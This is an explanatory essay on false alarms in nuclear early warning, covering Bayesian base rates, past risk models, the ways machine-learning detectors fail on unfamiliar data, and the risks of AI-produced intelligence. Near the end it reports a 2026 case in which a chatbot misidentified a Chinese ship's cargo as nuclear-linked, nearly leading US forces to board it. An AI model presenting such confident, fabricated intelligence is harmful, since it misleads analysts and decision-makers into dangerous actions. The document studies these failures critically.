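Every alarm described so far was false. Even a very good warning system would produce mostly false alarms, because nuclear attacks are far rarer than the faults, natural phenomena and harmless launches that resemble them. An event's base rate is how often it happens, regardless of what a detector reports. When the base rate is low enough, even a small error rate produces more false alarms than real ones.

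### A worked example

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, combines the base rate with the detector's performance. Let *a* be the number of real attacks per year, *d* the share of them that the system detects, and *f* the number of serious false alarms per year. The probability that a given alarm is real is the rate of real alarms divided by the rate of all alarms:

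P(real | alarm) = (*d* × *a*) / (*d* × *a* + *f*)

Suppose that a real attack happens once every 1,000 years, that the system detects 99 per cent of attacks, and that it produces a serious false alarm once every 10 years. Over 10,000 years it would produce about 10 real alarms and 1,000 false ones, so about 1 per cent of its alarms would be real.

Raising the detection rate to 100 per cent would barely change this figure. Cutting false alarms tenfold would raise it to about 9 per cent, and cutting them a hundredfold would raise it to about 50 per cent, so about half of all alarms would still be false.

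The calculation assumes that the leader knows only that an alarm has occurred, but further evidence changes the odds. If a radar that would detect 95 per cent of real attacks picks up nothing, the odds that the attack is real fall about twentyfold. The crews had this kind of evidence in 1979 and 1980, but it takes minutes to arrive.

Even a perfect detector of missile launches would not solve the problem, because most launches aren't attacks. The Soviet Union tested 50 to 60 missiles a year in the early 1980s, according to *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?*, an article from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks. If a real attack came once in 1,000 years, that rate of testing would produce more than 50,000 harmless launches for every attack. Warning crews can dismiss most of them by checking the predicted point of impact, but that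 too takes time.

### False alarms against missed attacks

A detector in effect scores each event by how much it resembles an attack, and its designers choose the score at which it raises an alarm. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but more missed attacks. In her master's thesis, *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (1985), US Navy lieutenant Barbara Marsh wrote that the military wants no chance of failing to respond to an attack and no chance of responding to one that isn't happening, but can't reduce one error without increasing the other. This trade-off applies to any given detector, but a better detector can reduce both errors because it separates attacks from harmless events more clearly.

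The table gives a hypothetical example in which the scores for harmless events and the scores for attacks each follow a bell curve. The averages of the two curves are three standard deviations apart for the ordinary detector and four for the better one.

| Detector | Threshold | Attacks missed | Harmless events that cause an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Low | 2% | 16% |
| Ordinary | High | 16% | 2% |
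| Better | Low | 0.1% | 16% |
| Better | High | 2% | 2% |

When a state using the low threshold replaces the ordinary detector with a better one, it can raise the threshold and have far fewer false alarms without missing more attacks. Or it can keep the threshold low and miss almost no attacks, but have as many false alarms as before.

A state that plans to launch on warning has reasons to choose a low alarm threshold. If it misses an attack, it may lose the silo missiles that launching on warning is meant to save, whereas a state prepared to ride out the attack can wait for better evidence. A late report also counts as a miss, so waiting for confirmation could turn a detected attack into a missed one. For a submarine-launched missile, Marsh found that waiting for a second kind of sensor would leave the president at most three minutes to decide, and often none. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green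 (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, expected the states most worried about their ability to retaliate to be most willing to accept risky automation, and the same worry would favour a low threshold.

NORAD's figures show that low-level alarms can multiply without more of them reaching senior officers. The number of conferences it held on possible threats rose every year, from 43 in 1977 to 255 in 1983. Marsh attributed the increase to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests and new criteria for calling a conference, but didn't say how much each contributed. NORAD held two threat assessment conferences, the next level up, each year from 1978 to 1980 and none in the following three years. The later stages of screening evidently filtered out the extra alarms, at least in those years.

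### What automation could improve

The best argument for automation here is that leaders would face fewer false alarms. If each serious false alarm has a 1 in 100 chance of ending in a launch, one false alarm every 10 years would lead to one mistaken launch every 1,000 years on average. With a tenth as many false alarms, there would be one mistaken launch every 10,000 years. About 91 per cent of the remaining alarms would still be false, but the risk of a mistaken launch would fall by nine-tenths, as long as people did not become more willing to believe an alarm.

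Horowitz and colleagues pointed out that automation has made airliners and nuclear power plants safer, and argued that it could also reduce accidents in nuclear operations and give leaders more time. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) noted in *Out of the Loop* that effective systems might make warning more accurate and timely. Neither paper measured the effect on false alarms. Experience with neglected equipment suggests that the effect could be large. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) argued in *False alarm, nuclear danger* that the breakdown of Russia's warning radars and satellites was increasing the risk of accidental nuclear war.

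It is harder to say how much the software now under development would help. If serious false alarms fell by 80 per cent, as false tracks did in the Space Force's proof-of-concept study, the chance that an alarm was real in the worked example would rise from 1 to about 5 per cent. But there is little reason to expect serious false alarms to fall by the same proportion as false tracks. Serious false alarms are the few that survive every stage of screening, and a filter may mainly remove tracks that operators would have dismissed anyway. The filter also would not have prevented the alarms of 1979 and 1980, because the false data entered the system after the sensors.

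### Calculations from the 1980s

Several researchers have tried to estimate the risk of inadvertent nuclear war, which begins when a state wrongly concludes that it is under attack and launches what it believes is a counterattack. Much of their work compares two launch rules. Marsh used "launch on warning" for a launch based on one kind of sensor and "launch under attack" for one that waits for two. Because both are launch on warning in the broader sense, this section calls them the "one-sensor rule" and the "two-sensor rule".

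Marsh counted six serious false alarms in about six years, or one a year. Under the one-sensor rule, the expected wait for an accidental war was therefore at least a year. It could be longer because an alarm would also have to last long enough to convince the president. Under the two-sensor rule, two false alarms would have to overlap for at least three minutes and point to roughly the same attack. She put the chance of a second alarm starting within 27 minutes of the first at about 0.00005, which gave an expected wait of more than 19,000 years.

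The gap between one year and 19,000 years shows how much a second sensor could help if its errors were independent of the first sensor's. Marsh assumed they were, and her conclusion that a president could be "virtually assured" of deciding correctly depends on that assumption.

Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986), in *Accidental Nuclear War*, looked at crises instead and were much more pessimistic. They thought both superpowers would feel forced to adopt launch on warning in a serious crisis, because otherwise they would have almost no time to decide. Using NORAD's data, they calculated that a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would then occur in about half of all lengthy crises. That figure is the probability of such an alarm, which would not necessarily lead to war.

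Marsh had already criticised an earlier model by Crissey and Sennott for counting every conference on a possible threat as a false alarm, and for assuming that a state would retaliate automatically if it could not resolve an alarm in time. Her second criticism is fair, since no American procedure required the president to launch. But the model correctly identified that even an unconvincing alarm can be dangerous if it lasts longer than the time available to investigate it.

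### The 2013 model and its range

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) combines these ideas in the most complete public model, a fault tree. A fault tree is a diagram that works back from a disaster to the combinations of events that could cause it. In this model, a mistaken launch requires a serious false alarm, its escalation to the level at which officers brief the leader, and a decision to launch. During a crisis, a low-level alarm can also start the sequence if nobody resolves it in time.

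The model treats false alarms as random events with a constant average rate. It assumes that the chance of an alarm remaining unresolved when the decision time runs out is *e*^(−*w*/*y*), where *w* is the decision time and *y* is the average time needed to resolve an alarm. If *y* is 3.5 minutes, the model's most likely value, about 1 per cent of alarms would outlast a decision time of 16 minutes, and about 40 per cent would outlast 3.25 minutes. Software that halved the time needed to resolve an alarm would reduce that 40 per cent to about 16. The software would make no difference if the decision time were zero.

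Barrett and colleagues took their alarm rates from NORAD's figures for 1977–83 and assumed that Russian systems performed similarly. They put the yearly chance of a US–Russian crisis at between 0 and 6 per cent, with 2 per cent most likely, and its length at between 13 and 30 days. They ran the model 10,000 times with different values drawn from these ranges. One version of the model allowed mistaken launches at any time, and the other allowed them only during a crisis.

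| Yearly probability of a mistaken launch | At any time | Only in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2% | 1% |
| Median | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| 90 per cent range | 0.02% to 7% | 0.001% to 5% |

The ranges are more informative than the averages. The top of the range is 350 times the bottom in the first version and 5,000 times in the second. Crises account for roughly half the average risk in the first version, even though the inputs imply that the two countries would be in crisis for only about 14 hours a year on average.

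The weakest input is the chance that a leader would launch after a false alarm had passed every earlier check. In their *Appendix and Supplement* (2013), Barrett and colleagues gave this chance a range that averages one in three during calm periods and one in two during a crisis. They had almost no evidence for either. The calm figure relies on a single case, the Norwegian rocket of 1995, and Podvig doubts that this alarm passed every earlier check. Without this case, the method would have raised the calm figure to one in two, because it treats complete ignorance as an even chance. Barrett and colleagues acknowledged that the method was better at producing ranges than best estimates.

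When Barrett and colleagues assumed a lower rate of false alarms, the estimated risk fell by a smaller proportion. They estimated the chance of promotion from the number of past alarms that were never promoted, so assuming fewer past alarms left weaker evidence that the screening works. The smaller drop in risk therefore reflects their uncertainty about the past. If a new detector cut future false alarms tenfold and nothing else changed, the risk from them would still fall tenfold.

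Barrett's later paper for the RAND Corporation, *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, kept almost the same tree for false alarms but attached no probabilities to it. It added trees for a conventional war that escalates and for a false signal in Russia's partly automatic retaliation system. The approach is useful for finding where a repair would help, and it doesn't suggest more precision than the data support.

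Two other estimates seem to agree with the 2013 model, although they cover more routes to war than false alarms. Martin Hellman, an American engineer, had earlier put the risk of a US–Russian nuclear war from all causes at about 1 per cent a year. Lundgren (2018), in *What Are the Odds?*, used Bayes' theorem to put the expected probability of nuclear war over the previous 66 years above 50 per cent, which corresponds to a constant risk of just over 1 per cent a year. All the estimates draw on the same short history, which rules out very little. By Barrett and colleagues' test, 37 years without an inadvertent war is enough to reject only a yearly risk above 8 per cent.

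Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, recommended this kind of analysis but saw significant challenges in transferring it from nuclear power and spaceflight to deterrence.

### If nobody knows the base rate

The base rate in the worked example is invented. No state has ever fired nuclear missiles at another, so there is no frequency to measure. Near misses don't supply one either. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018) listed 60 historical incidents in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* but derived no probability from them, because experts disagree about how close each came to war.

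The next table repeats the calculation with other base rates, still assuming that the system detects 99 per cent of attacks.

| Real attacks | False alarms once in 10 years | Once in 100 years | Once in 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 100 years | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| Once in 1,000 years | 1% | 9% | 50% |
| Once in 10,000 years | 0.1% | 1% | 9% |

A tenfold error in the base rate changes the estimated chance that an alarm is real about as much as a tenfold improvement in the detector does. The objection therefore means that we can't know whether 1 per cent or 9 per cent of alarms are real. Most alarms are still false, though, as long as attacks are rarer than serious false alarms. They clearly have been in peacetime, since NORAD has had several serious false alarms and no attack.

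### When a crisis raises it

The base rate also changes with events. Suppose a grave crisis raises the chance of an attack in the coming month to 1 per cent. If serious false alarms still come once in 10 years, the chance that an alarm is real rises from 1 per cent to about 54 per cent. A leader who dismissed every alarm as a probable malfunction would then be making a serious mistake.

But a crisis may also increase the number of false alarms that leaders take seriously. Barrett and colleagues quoted Bruce Blair's account of NORAD's procedures, which gave equal weight to satellites, radar and strategic intelligence and treated any two of them as grounds for high confidence in an attack. Once intelligence pointed to an attack, a false alarm from a single sensor could be enough. NORAD was also prepared to treat an unexplained sensor failure during a crisis as a sign of attack. Barrett's RAND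 paper describes a hypothetical case in which a Russian satellite detects flares near American missile fields and is then destroyed by orbital debris, and its operators wonder whether someone sabotaged it.

If these rules raised the rate of serious false alarms to one a month, the chance that an alarm was real would fall from 54 per cent back to about 1 per cent. That rate is plausible because NORAD's 1983 pace would produce about 21 conferences on possible threats a month, and only one would have to remain unresolved. The leader would have to judge which of the two changes was larger, with little evidence about either.

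### What engineers can supply

Engineers can lower the rate of false alarms, and with better detectors they can do so without missing more attacks. This is worth doing even if most alarms remain false. But someone must still choose a threshold, and that choice depends on how a government weighs a mistaken launch against the loss of its missile force.

Engineers cannot calculate the base rate of attacks from sensor data, and a confidence score on the screen may hide the fact that it is unknown. Suppose that engineers train a classifier on equal numbers of simulated attacks and harmless events, and that it correctly reports 99 per cent confidence for a new event. That score assumes that attacks are as common as harmless events. If only one in 1,000 of the events it classifies in service is an attack, the same evidence implies a probability of about 9 per cent. Engineers can correct the score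 for any given base rate, but during a crisis that number would have to come from intelligence analysts and political leaders. A display could instead show how much more likely the sensor data would be in an attack than in a false alarm. This would be less misleading, but the officers in the conference would have to estimate the base rate themselves within a few minutes.

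## How do machine-learning detectors fail on events they were not trained on?

Correcting a detector's confidence score for the base rate helps only if the score accurately reflects the sensor data. Engineers can check this for events that resemble the training data, but a nuclear attack or a harmless rocket of an unfamiliar type may not resemble that data. In such cases, a learned detector can be wrong even when its score indicates near certainty.

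### How a classifier sorts launches

One feature a classifier compares is how a track changes over time. Arms Control Wonk's *SBIRS* (2008) describes how a rocket's plume dims in the infrared as the rocket climbs through a layer roughly 70 to 90 kilometres up. A heat source that dims at that height is more likely to be a rocket than a sunlit cloud.

*Machine Learning for Launch Assessment* (Dichter, 2021) describes a simple classifier funded by the US Air Force Research Laboratory. It stores the second-by-second altitude and speed of 122 launches by three rocket manufacturers, taken from public webcasts. When it receives up to 30 seconds of data on a new launch, it compares them with every stored launch, stretching the timing so that similar manoeuvres line up. It then finds the three closest matches, gives extra weight to rare kinds of launch, and picks the manufacturer with the most weight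 among them.

Dichter tested the tool by removing one launch at a time from the database and treating it as unknown. In 100,000 trials, the best version named the wrong manufacturer about 12 per cent of the time. It recognised 71 per cent of one manufacturer's rockets from a single observation and 87 per cent from 30 seconds of data. Errors were more likely for launches on unusual paths, because the database held no close matches and the tool used distant ones instead.

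The tool assigns every rocket to one of three manufacturers, so it would misidentify a rocket built by a fourth. A neural network, the kind of program behind most current image recognition, condenses its examples into parameters instead of storing them, but an ordinary one is also limited to the labels in its training data.

### Training data for an attack that has never happened

Warning satellites have recorded decades of missile tests, space launches and missiles fired in regional wars, but never a mass nuclear attack. Rautenbach (2022), in *On Integrating Artificial Intelligence With Nuclear Control*, pointed out that the records are extensive for older ballistic missiles, but data on newer ones may have to be simulated.

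Simulators can supply data where real measurements are missing. The Missile Defense Agency (2012) described software that models a missile's plume and heat from launch to re-entry, for conditions "beyond pre-existing experimental measurement databases". Researchers in neighbouring fields also use simulated data. *A Comprehensive Survey on Synthetic Infrared Image synthesis* (2024) recommends simulated scenes because infrared training images are much harder to find than ordinary colour ones. According to *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (2025), radar recognition needs thousands of labelled examples, which may be infeasible to collect in defence because an object's radar signature changes with the viewing angle, the sensor and the surroundings.

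A simulator needs a value for everything it models, including things that only the adversary knows. *Space-based Missile Defense* (2026) assumes that an attacking missile's engines burn for three minutes and that it takes at most another 30 seconds to release its warheads. It also cites presenters from the consultancy Booz Allen, who estimate that the two phases together last about five minutes for a typical long-range missile and seven to eight for a North Korean one. Each estimate may be reasonable for the missiles it describes, but a detector trained on one set of values may do badly on missiles that match another.

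Testing on simulated data does not reveal such mistakes. For *Exo-atmospheric Discrimination of Thrust Termination Debris and Missile Segments* (1998), Resch trained a neural network to pick out a warhead from the surrounding debris, for use in an interceptor. The network found the warhead in 97 per cent of cases, with a false alarm rate of 5 per cent. Resch tested it on scenarios left out of training, but the same models had generated all 90 scenarios and represented debris as flat rectangular plates. The result measures how well the network learned the simulator, but not how far the simulator differs from real debris.

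### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between a system's training data and the data it receives in service. It causes errors because a network can use any pattern that separates the labelled examples, including accidental ones.

A network trained for nuclear warning could learn to distinguish simulated data from real data rather than attacks from other launches. No launch that US sensors have recorded was a nuclear attack, so all the training examples of attacks must be simulated. The network might identify them by some trace of the simulator, such as unusually regular noise. It would then do very well in tests but miss a real attack, because the data would come from real sensors. Engineers can guard against this by also simulating launches that aren't nuclear attacks, though subtle differences may remain.

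A new sensor or viewing angle can also cause a shift. In 2021, Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* described an experimental target-recognition program that first worked with one sensor's slanting view of a single surface-to-surface missile. The program then had to find several missiles in data from a second sensor, which looked almost straight down. Major General Daniel Simpson, who blamed the training data, said that the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", although its confidence level implied that it was right 90 per cent of the time.

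The figures are a general's spoken estimate without a sample size, though people often cite the case as a published experiment. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles also changed together, so the test doesn't show which change caused the failure. The case is still relevant because a warning system trained only on single test launches would face a similar jump from one missile to many.

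Recent research has not solved the problem. *Conditional Generative Models for High-Resolution Range Profiles* (2026), a paper on radar echoes from ships, calls the effect of viewing angle critical. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) says a radar system needs to cope with new target types and unseen conditions. In infrared images, a distant target is a faint spot without texture. *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026) says deep-learning methods are meant to handle every difficulty "by learning all the situations", but engineers can't train a detector on every situation that could arise in a nuclear attack.

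Developers can do much to prepare a detector for new viewing angles and sensors. They can collect real data from each new satellite during test launches, and they can leave whole categories of data out of training to test how the detector performs on them. *YOLOatr* (2025), a study of target recognition in thermal images, separates earlier work by whether the test images were correlated with the training images. A high score on correlated images may show only that the network has memorized the scene.

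### High confidence in a wrong answer

Suppose engineers train a detector on single test launches to separate ballistic missiles from space launchers. To keep the arithmetic short, it uses one feature, the time *t* in minutes for which the engines burn. The missiles in the training data burned for three to five minutes and the space launchers for eight to ten. Training produces a score *s* and a stated probability that the object is a missile:

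*s* = 3 × (6.5 − *t*)

P(missile) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*s*))

One day a research institute launches a new type of rocket, and the warning crew receives no notice of the launch, as happened with the Norwegian rocket in 1995. The new rocket burns for two minutes.

| Object | Burn time | Stated probability of a missile |
|---|---|---|
| Slowest-burning missile in the training data | 5 min | 98.9% |
| Fastest-burning space launcher in the training data | 8 min | 1.1% |
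| New research rocket | 2 min | 99.9999% |
| New slow-burning missile | 7.5 min | 5% |

The detector gives the research rocket a higher probability of being a missile than any missile in its training data, although that data includes no two-minute burns. The formula's confidence rises with distance from the dividing line at 6.5 minutes, and the new rocket is far from that line. In the last row, the detector makes the opposite error and misclassifies a new type of enemy missile as a space launcher. Real software uses dozens of features, which makes both errors less crude and harder to foresee.

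The crew would see an ordinary launch report. According to Microwaves & RF's *SBIRS GEO Satellites Track Missiles Using Infrared Data*, a report from the US infrared satellites gives the missile type, launch point, time, compass heading and predicted point of impact, and operators review it before release. If the learned detector supplied the type, the report would read "ballistic missile" with a confidence that rounds to 100 per cent. The launch point, time and heading would all be correct, which would make the wrong type more believable. Nothing in the report would show that the burn time lay outside the training data.

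In *Machine Learning Systems in Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Architecture*, a 2019 thesis, US Navy lieutenant Falcone recounts an experiment in which an image classifier labelled a picture of static a lion with 99.99 per cent confidence. The researchers had deliberately searched for images that would produce this kind of error, so the experiment shows that it is possible but not how common it is. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) still treats overconfident predictions on unfamiliar inputs as a problem to solve.

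The usual correction is calibration, which adjusts the detector's confidence scores so that answers with 90 per cent confidence are right about 90 per cent of the time. Engineers calibrate on labelled examples, so the adjustment may not hold once those examples no longer represent the detector's inputs.

### Bias from labels and assumptions about an adversary

A detector can also reproduce its builders' beliefs, sometimes only because the data are uneven. *Characterization of LEO Satellites With All-Sky Photometric Signatures* (2022) found that its satellite classifier was biased because some types had far fewer observations than others. Engineers can correct this by collecting more data or changing the weights, if they know the true proportions of each type.

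Assumptions about an adversary are harder to correct. Falcone expected nuclear decision-support systems to learn from wargames because there were too few real crises to train them on. In a sample of 26 strategic wargames that he cited, players used nuclear weapons twice, while no president used them in the real crises of the Cold War. Software trained on the games would therefore overestimate the chance of nuclear use. The players who represent the enemy may also misjudge its strategy, or have little freedom to surprise the players representing their own country. In Millennium Challenge, an American wargame in 2002, the officer playing the enemy devastated the US forces with unconventional tactics. The organisers restarted the game and scripted most of it so that the United States would win.

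The bias can go either way. Falcone considered whether a model should count Chinese missile submarines that no satellite has photographed in port. Counting them overstates the threat if they can't yet launch nuclear missiles, and leaving them out understates it if they can.

Wargame bias mostly affects strategic warning and advice to leaders, since sorting heat tracks doesn't require predicting a president's choices. But the simulated attacks used to train a track classifier also include guesses about how many missiles an enemy would fire, from where and in what order. In June 1980, American crews rightly disbelieved an alarm partly because the numbers did not follow the expected sequence. If engineers build the same expectation into the training data, the detector may reject a real attack that follows an unexpected plan.

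A detector can also fail because its training labels were made for a different purpose. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines the 2011 US rules for missile warning, which put speed ahead of certainty for missiles fired within a theatre of war and allow more false reports. A classifier trained on those reports without later corrections would carry the same tolerance for false reports into nuclear warning, where the rules require unambiguous information.

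### Opacity and explanation tools

The crew can't easily detect any of these failures, because a neural network's output looks the same whether it is based on a thousand similar launches or on an artifact of the simulator. Some learned systems are less opaque. Dichter's tool can display the stored launch that best matches the new one, with a similarity score between zero and one, and a low score would warn the crew that even the best match was poor. However, such a tool may be less accurate on large and complicated data, where neural networks do best.

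Explanation tools estimate which features most influenced an output. They might help developers discover before deployment that a detector relies on the simulator's noise. They would help a crew less. For the research rocket above, a perfect explanation would be that the detector classified it as a missile because the burn was short. That sounds like a good reason, but the crew wouldn't learn from it that the training data contained no burn that short.

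*Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports a more practical approach. Cropsey, an Air Force official, wants to restrict AI to narrow uses in which operators have "a fairly good intuition" of what the results should look like. This suits the daily sorting of tracks, where crews see thousands of examples a month, but no crew has that kind of experience of a nuclear attack.

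### Flagging unfamiliar events

A detector could instead be designed to output "unknown". *Multi-Domain Supervised Contrastive Learning for UAV Radio-Frequency Open-Set Recognition* (2025), a study of identifying drones by their radio signals, defines the task as labelling known classes correctly and assigning everything else to one extra class. Most methods score how unusual an input is and flag it if the score exceeds a threshold.

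Researchers grade these methods by AUROC, the chance that a method gives a random unfamiliar input a higher score than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 50 per cent. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) compared ten standard methods on five sets of unfamiliar images. On the hardest set, their AUROCs ranged from 49 to 73 per cent. The highest AUROC on any set was 98 per cent, which the ViM method achieved on pictures of textures.

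ViM did not keep that lead in other tests. In *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), it scored 55 per cent on medical images from sources far removed from the training data, while another method scored 98.5. That other method scored only 46 per cent, slightly worse than guessing, on images with a moderate amount of surgical smoke. So a good method exists for many kinds of unfamiliar input, but engineers need examples of that input to find out which method works. Missile tracks may be easier than photographs because physics limits what they can look like, but these experiments don't show whether they are.

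Flags also create work because many correct answers get flagged along with the mistakes. *RAT* (2025) tested four existing methods for catching the mistakes of an image classifier that was 97.55 per cent accurate. To catch 95 per cent of the mistakes, the methods also had to reject between 53 and 91 per cent of the correct answers. If the lowest of these rates applied to the 6,500 potential missile events that Space Force personnel follow each month, they would have to recheck about 3,500 of them. The paper proposes an improved method, so these rates may fall.

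With a flag, the detector would label the research rocket "unknown" instead of confidently misidentifying it. That is an improvement, but a new enemy missile would produce the same flag, and the crew would still have to find out which it was before the decision time ran out.

### Several models and guaranteed error rates

Engineers can train several models and treat disagreement between them as a warning. Suppose five versions of the burn-time detector had dividing lines at different points between 6 and 7 minutes. For an object that burns for 6.5 minutes, they would give probabilities of a missile ranging from 18 to 82 per cent, and the crew would know to be careful. For the two-minute rocket, all five would give a probability above 99.999 per cent. Models trained on the same data can have the same gaps, so their agreement is weak evidence about an event outside that data. Models built on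 different features or different simulators would be more likely to disagree.

Conformal prediction is a technique that guarantees a maximum error rate. Engineers set aside *n* labelled events that they did not use in training, and score how badly the detector's output fits the true label of each. To guarantee an error rate of at most *α*, they rank the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up, as a cut-off. For a new event, the detector then lists every label that scores no worse than the cut-off. The list contains the true label with a probability of at least 1 − *α*, even if the model is poor, because a poor model produces longer lists.

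The proof assumes that the new event and the *n* earlier ones are exchangeable, as if all were drawn at random from the same source. The first nuclear attack would not be a random draw from tests and simulations. An adversary who tried to mislead the sensors would also violate the assumption. Falcone quoted the analyst Paul Scharre's view that no known method fully protects learning algorithms from such deception.

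Even where the assumption holds, the guarantee covers only average performance across all events. If one event in 1,000 is an attack, a detector that misses every attack and gets everything else right has an error rate of 0.1 per cent. To calculate a separate guarantee for attacks, engineers would need data from a set of real attacks.

### Rules from physics

Rules based on physics depend much less on past examples. Once a ballistic missile's engines stop, gravity determines most of its remaining path, so a computer can estimate where it will land even if nobody has seen that type of missile before. Engineers have to design such rules by hand, which Part 2 of *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* describes as a drawback compared with networks that find their own features. For nuclear warning, designing rules by hand also has an advantage, because an engineer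 can inspect them.

Dichter considered physics-based prediction too slow for classifying a launch in real time, and estimates from a few seconds of data unreliable. This objection can't apply to every use of prediction, because satellite launch reports already include a predicted impact point. But that prediction is uncertain while the engines are still burning, and it is less dependable for hypersonic weapons, which can change course in flight. *Advanced Prediction of Hypersonic Missile Trajectories with CNN-LSTM-GRU Architectures* (2025) proposes a learned predictor for these weapons, but it is built on a simulated trajectory, so the problem of training data remains.

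Keeping both kinds of system is sensible, but someone must decide what happens when they disagree. The state will have more false alarms if either system can raise an alarm alone, and will miss more attacks if both must agree. For the research rocket, it would be best to show the crew the disagreement by displaying the predicted impact in the open sea beside the label "ballistic missile".

With these methods, engineers can substantially reduce errors about single launches, including launches of new rockets. A new type of rocket also becomes familiar after a few tests. Detectors may not need an example of a mass attack to recognize one, since it would consist of many launches towards the same country, and salvos in regional wars provide some practice. But engineers can't collect data in advance on the conditions of a nuclear war, such as hundreds of overlapping plumes, damaged sensors and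 nuclear explosions that interfere with infrared and radar. They will have to assume values for these conditions, which they could first measure only during an attack.

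## What happens when AI-written intelligence shapes how a warning is read?

Crews and leaders judge a sensor alarm against what they already believe about the adversary. In 1960 a Soviet attack was hard to believe because Khrushchev was in New York, and in 1983 Petrov doubted that the United States would start a war with a handful of missiles. These beliefs come partly from strategic warning, the intelligence gathered before any launch. Agencies now use AI to produce some of this intelligence, and an error in it can make a false alarm look plausible even if every sensor and classifier performs as usual.

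### How a false report makes a false alarm plausible

Bayes' rule can be written in terms of odds:

odds after the alarm = odds before the alarm × (chance of these sensor data in an attack ÷ chance of these data otherwise)

Suppose the warning data are 1,000 times more likely in an attack than on a day without one. A leader who had put the chance of an attack that day at 1 in 100,000 should now put it at about 1 per cent. If a mistaken intelligence report had already raised the leader's estimate to 1 in 1,000, the same data would raise it to about 50 per cent. A falsely reassuring report would lower the estimate and make a real attack look more like a malfunction.

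Nobody does this calculation during a missile conference, but written procedures can have the same effect. Under the NORAD procedures that Blair described, a false intelligence report could have counted as one of the two sources needed for high confidence in an attack. Agahi warned that AI-generated assessments could influence decisions while leaving out important information or uncertainties.

### RYaN, the Soviet search for signs of attack

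The Soviet programme that tracked indicators of an American first strike was called RYaN, from the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack". Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, started it in 1981. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain, later published some of Moscow's instructions. Officers were to count lit windows in government buildings at night, watch the movements of senior officials, and look for a rise in the price paid to blood donors, although Britain does not pay blood donors.

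According to a 1990 report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel that advises the White House, the computer model weighed some 40,000 military, economic and political factors to express Soviet strength as a percentage of American strength. It did not detect missiles. Soviet officials reasoned that the United States might be tempted to strike if the figure fell too low. Using the figure as a warning therefore depended on a theory about American intentions that the model could not test.

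Collecting indicators didn't test it either. Gordievsky recalled that officers in London did not believe an attack was coming, but reported the signs anyway because Moscow had asked for them. Moscow took the reports as grounds for concern and asked for more. A lit window is evidence of an attack only if windows are lit less often when no attack is being prepared, and officers who report only alarming signs can't show that.

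Historians disagree about how much harm RYaN did. Simon Miles has argued that it was still at an early stage in 1983 and that popular accounts exaggerate the Soviet war scare. Petrov still correctly judged that year's alarm to be false. RYaN is better evidence that a warning programme can reinforce its own assumptions than that those assumptions nearly caused a war. AI could reinforce assumptions in the same way if analysts have a program search millions of documents for signs of attack and never check how often those signs appear in ordinary weeks.

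### Forecasting models and language models

Two kinds of AI could now do parts of RYaN's work. A forecasting model estimates the probability of an event from a set of indicators. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, learns from huge amounts of text to write text, such as a summary of intelligence reports.

Forecasts are easier to check because analysts can compare the probabilities with what happened. Fortune (2024) reported that the contractor Rhombus Power used generative AI to predict Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine four months ahead, with 80 per cent certainty. But a forecaster who gave 80 per cent to every threatened invasion would also have predicted this one, so a customer would need to see all the forecasts, including the failures. Rhombus also says that it alerts governments to imminent North Korean missile launches. These launches are frequent enough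 for a customer to measure how accurate the alerts are, but nobody can measure accuracy that way for warnings of nuclear attack.

A language model's summary may contain no probability that can be checked against outcomes. It can state a wrong fact, drop a caveat or join two unrelated reports and still read like competent analysis. Interest in such tools extends beyond the United States. *Artificial Eyes*, a study by Recorded Future, which sells threat intelligence, describes a December 2024 patent application from a Chinese state-owned defence institute. The institute proposed to train a military language model on public, human, signals, satellite and technical intelligence to support every phase of intelligence work. The application does not establish that the institute has built a working system.

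### The Chinese ship

On 18 September 2026 CNN reported that a false intelligence report had nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East that spring, during the war with Iran. According to The Tribune's *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US-China military confrontation*, which relays CNN's account, a US Special Operations Command analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, which claimed the ship was carrying components linked to a nuclear weapons programme.

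Four anonymous sources told CNN that the military had moved to intercept the ship. According to the Azerbaijani news agency Report (2026), two of the sources said that armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said that aircraft were already in the air. Officials found the error when they examined the intelligence report more closely just before the operation.

No official has publicly confirmed this account. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN, which could not learn what the cargo was or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product (Hindustan Times, *US military AI blunder*). US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, did not immediately comment either (The Straits Times, *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship*, 2026). CNN's story also does not explain exactly how the analyst used AI or how officials discovered the mistake (Keating,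 *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, 2026). The claim that the incident "almost started a war" is one source's opinion, and nobody knows how China would have responded to a boarding.

It is also unclear how much the chatbot is to blame. Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford wargaming specialist and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question where their data came from. She thought AI made it easier to be confident in an assessment while seeing less of its sources.

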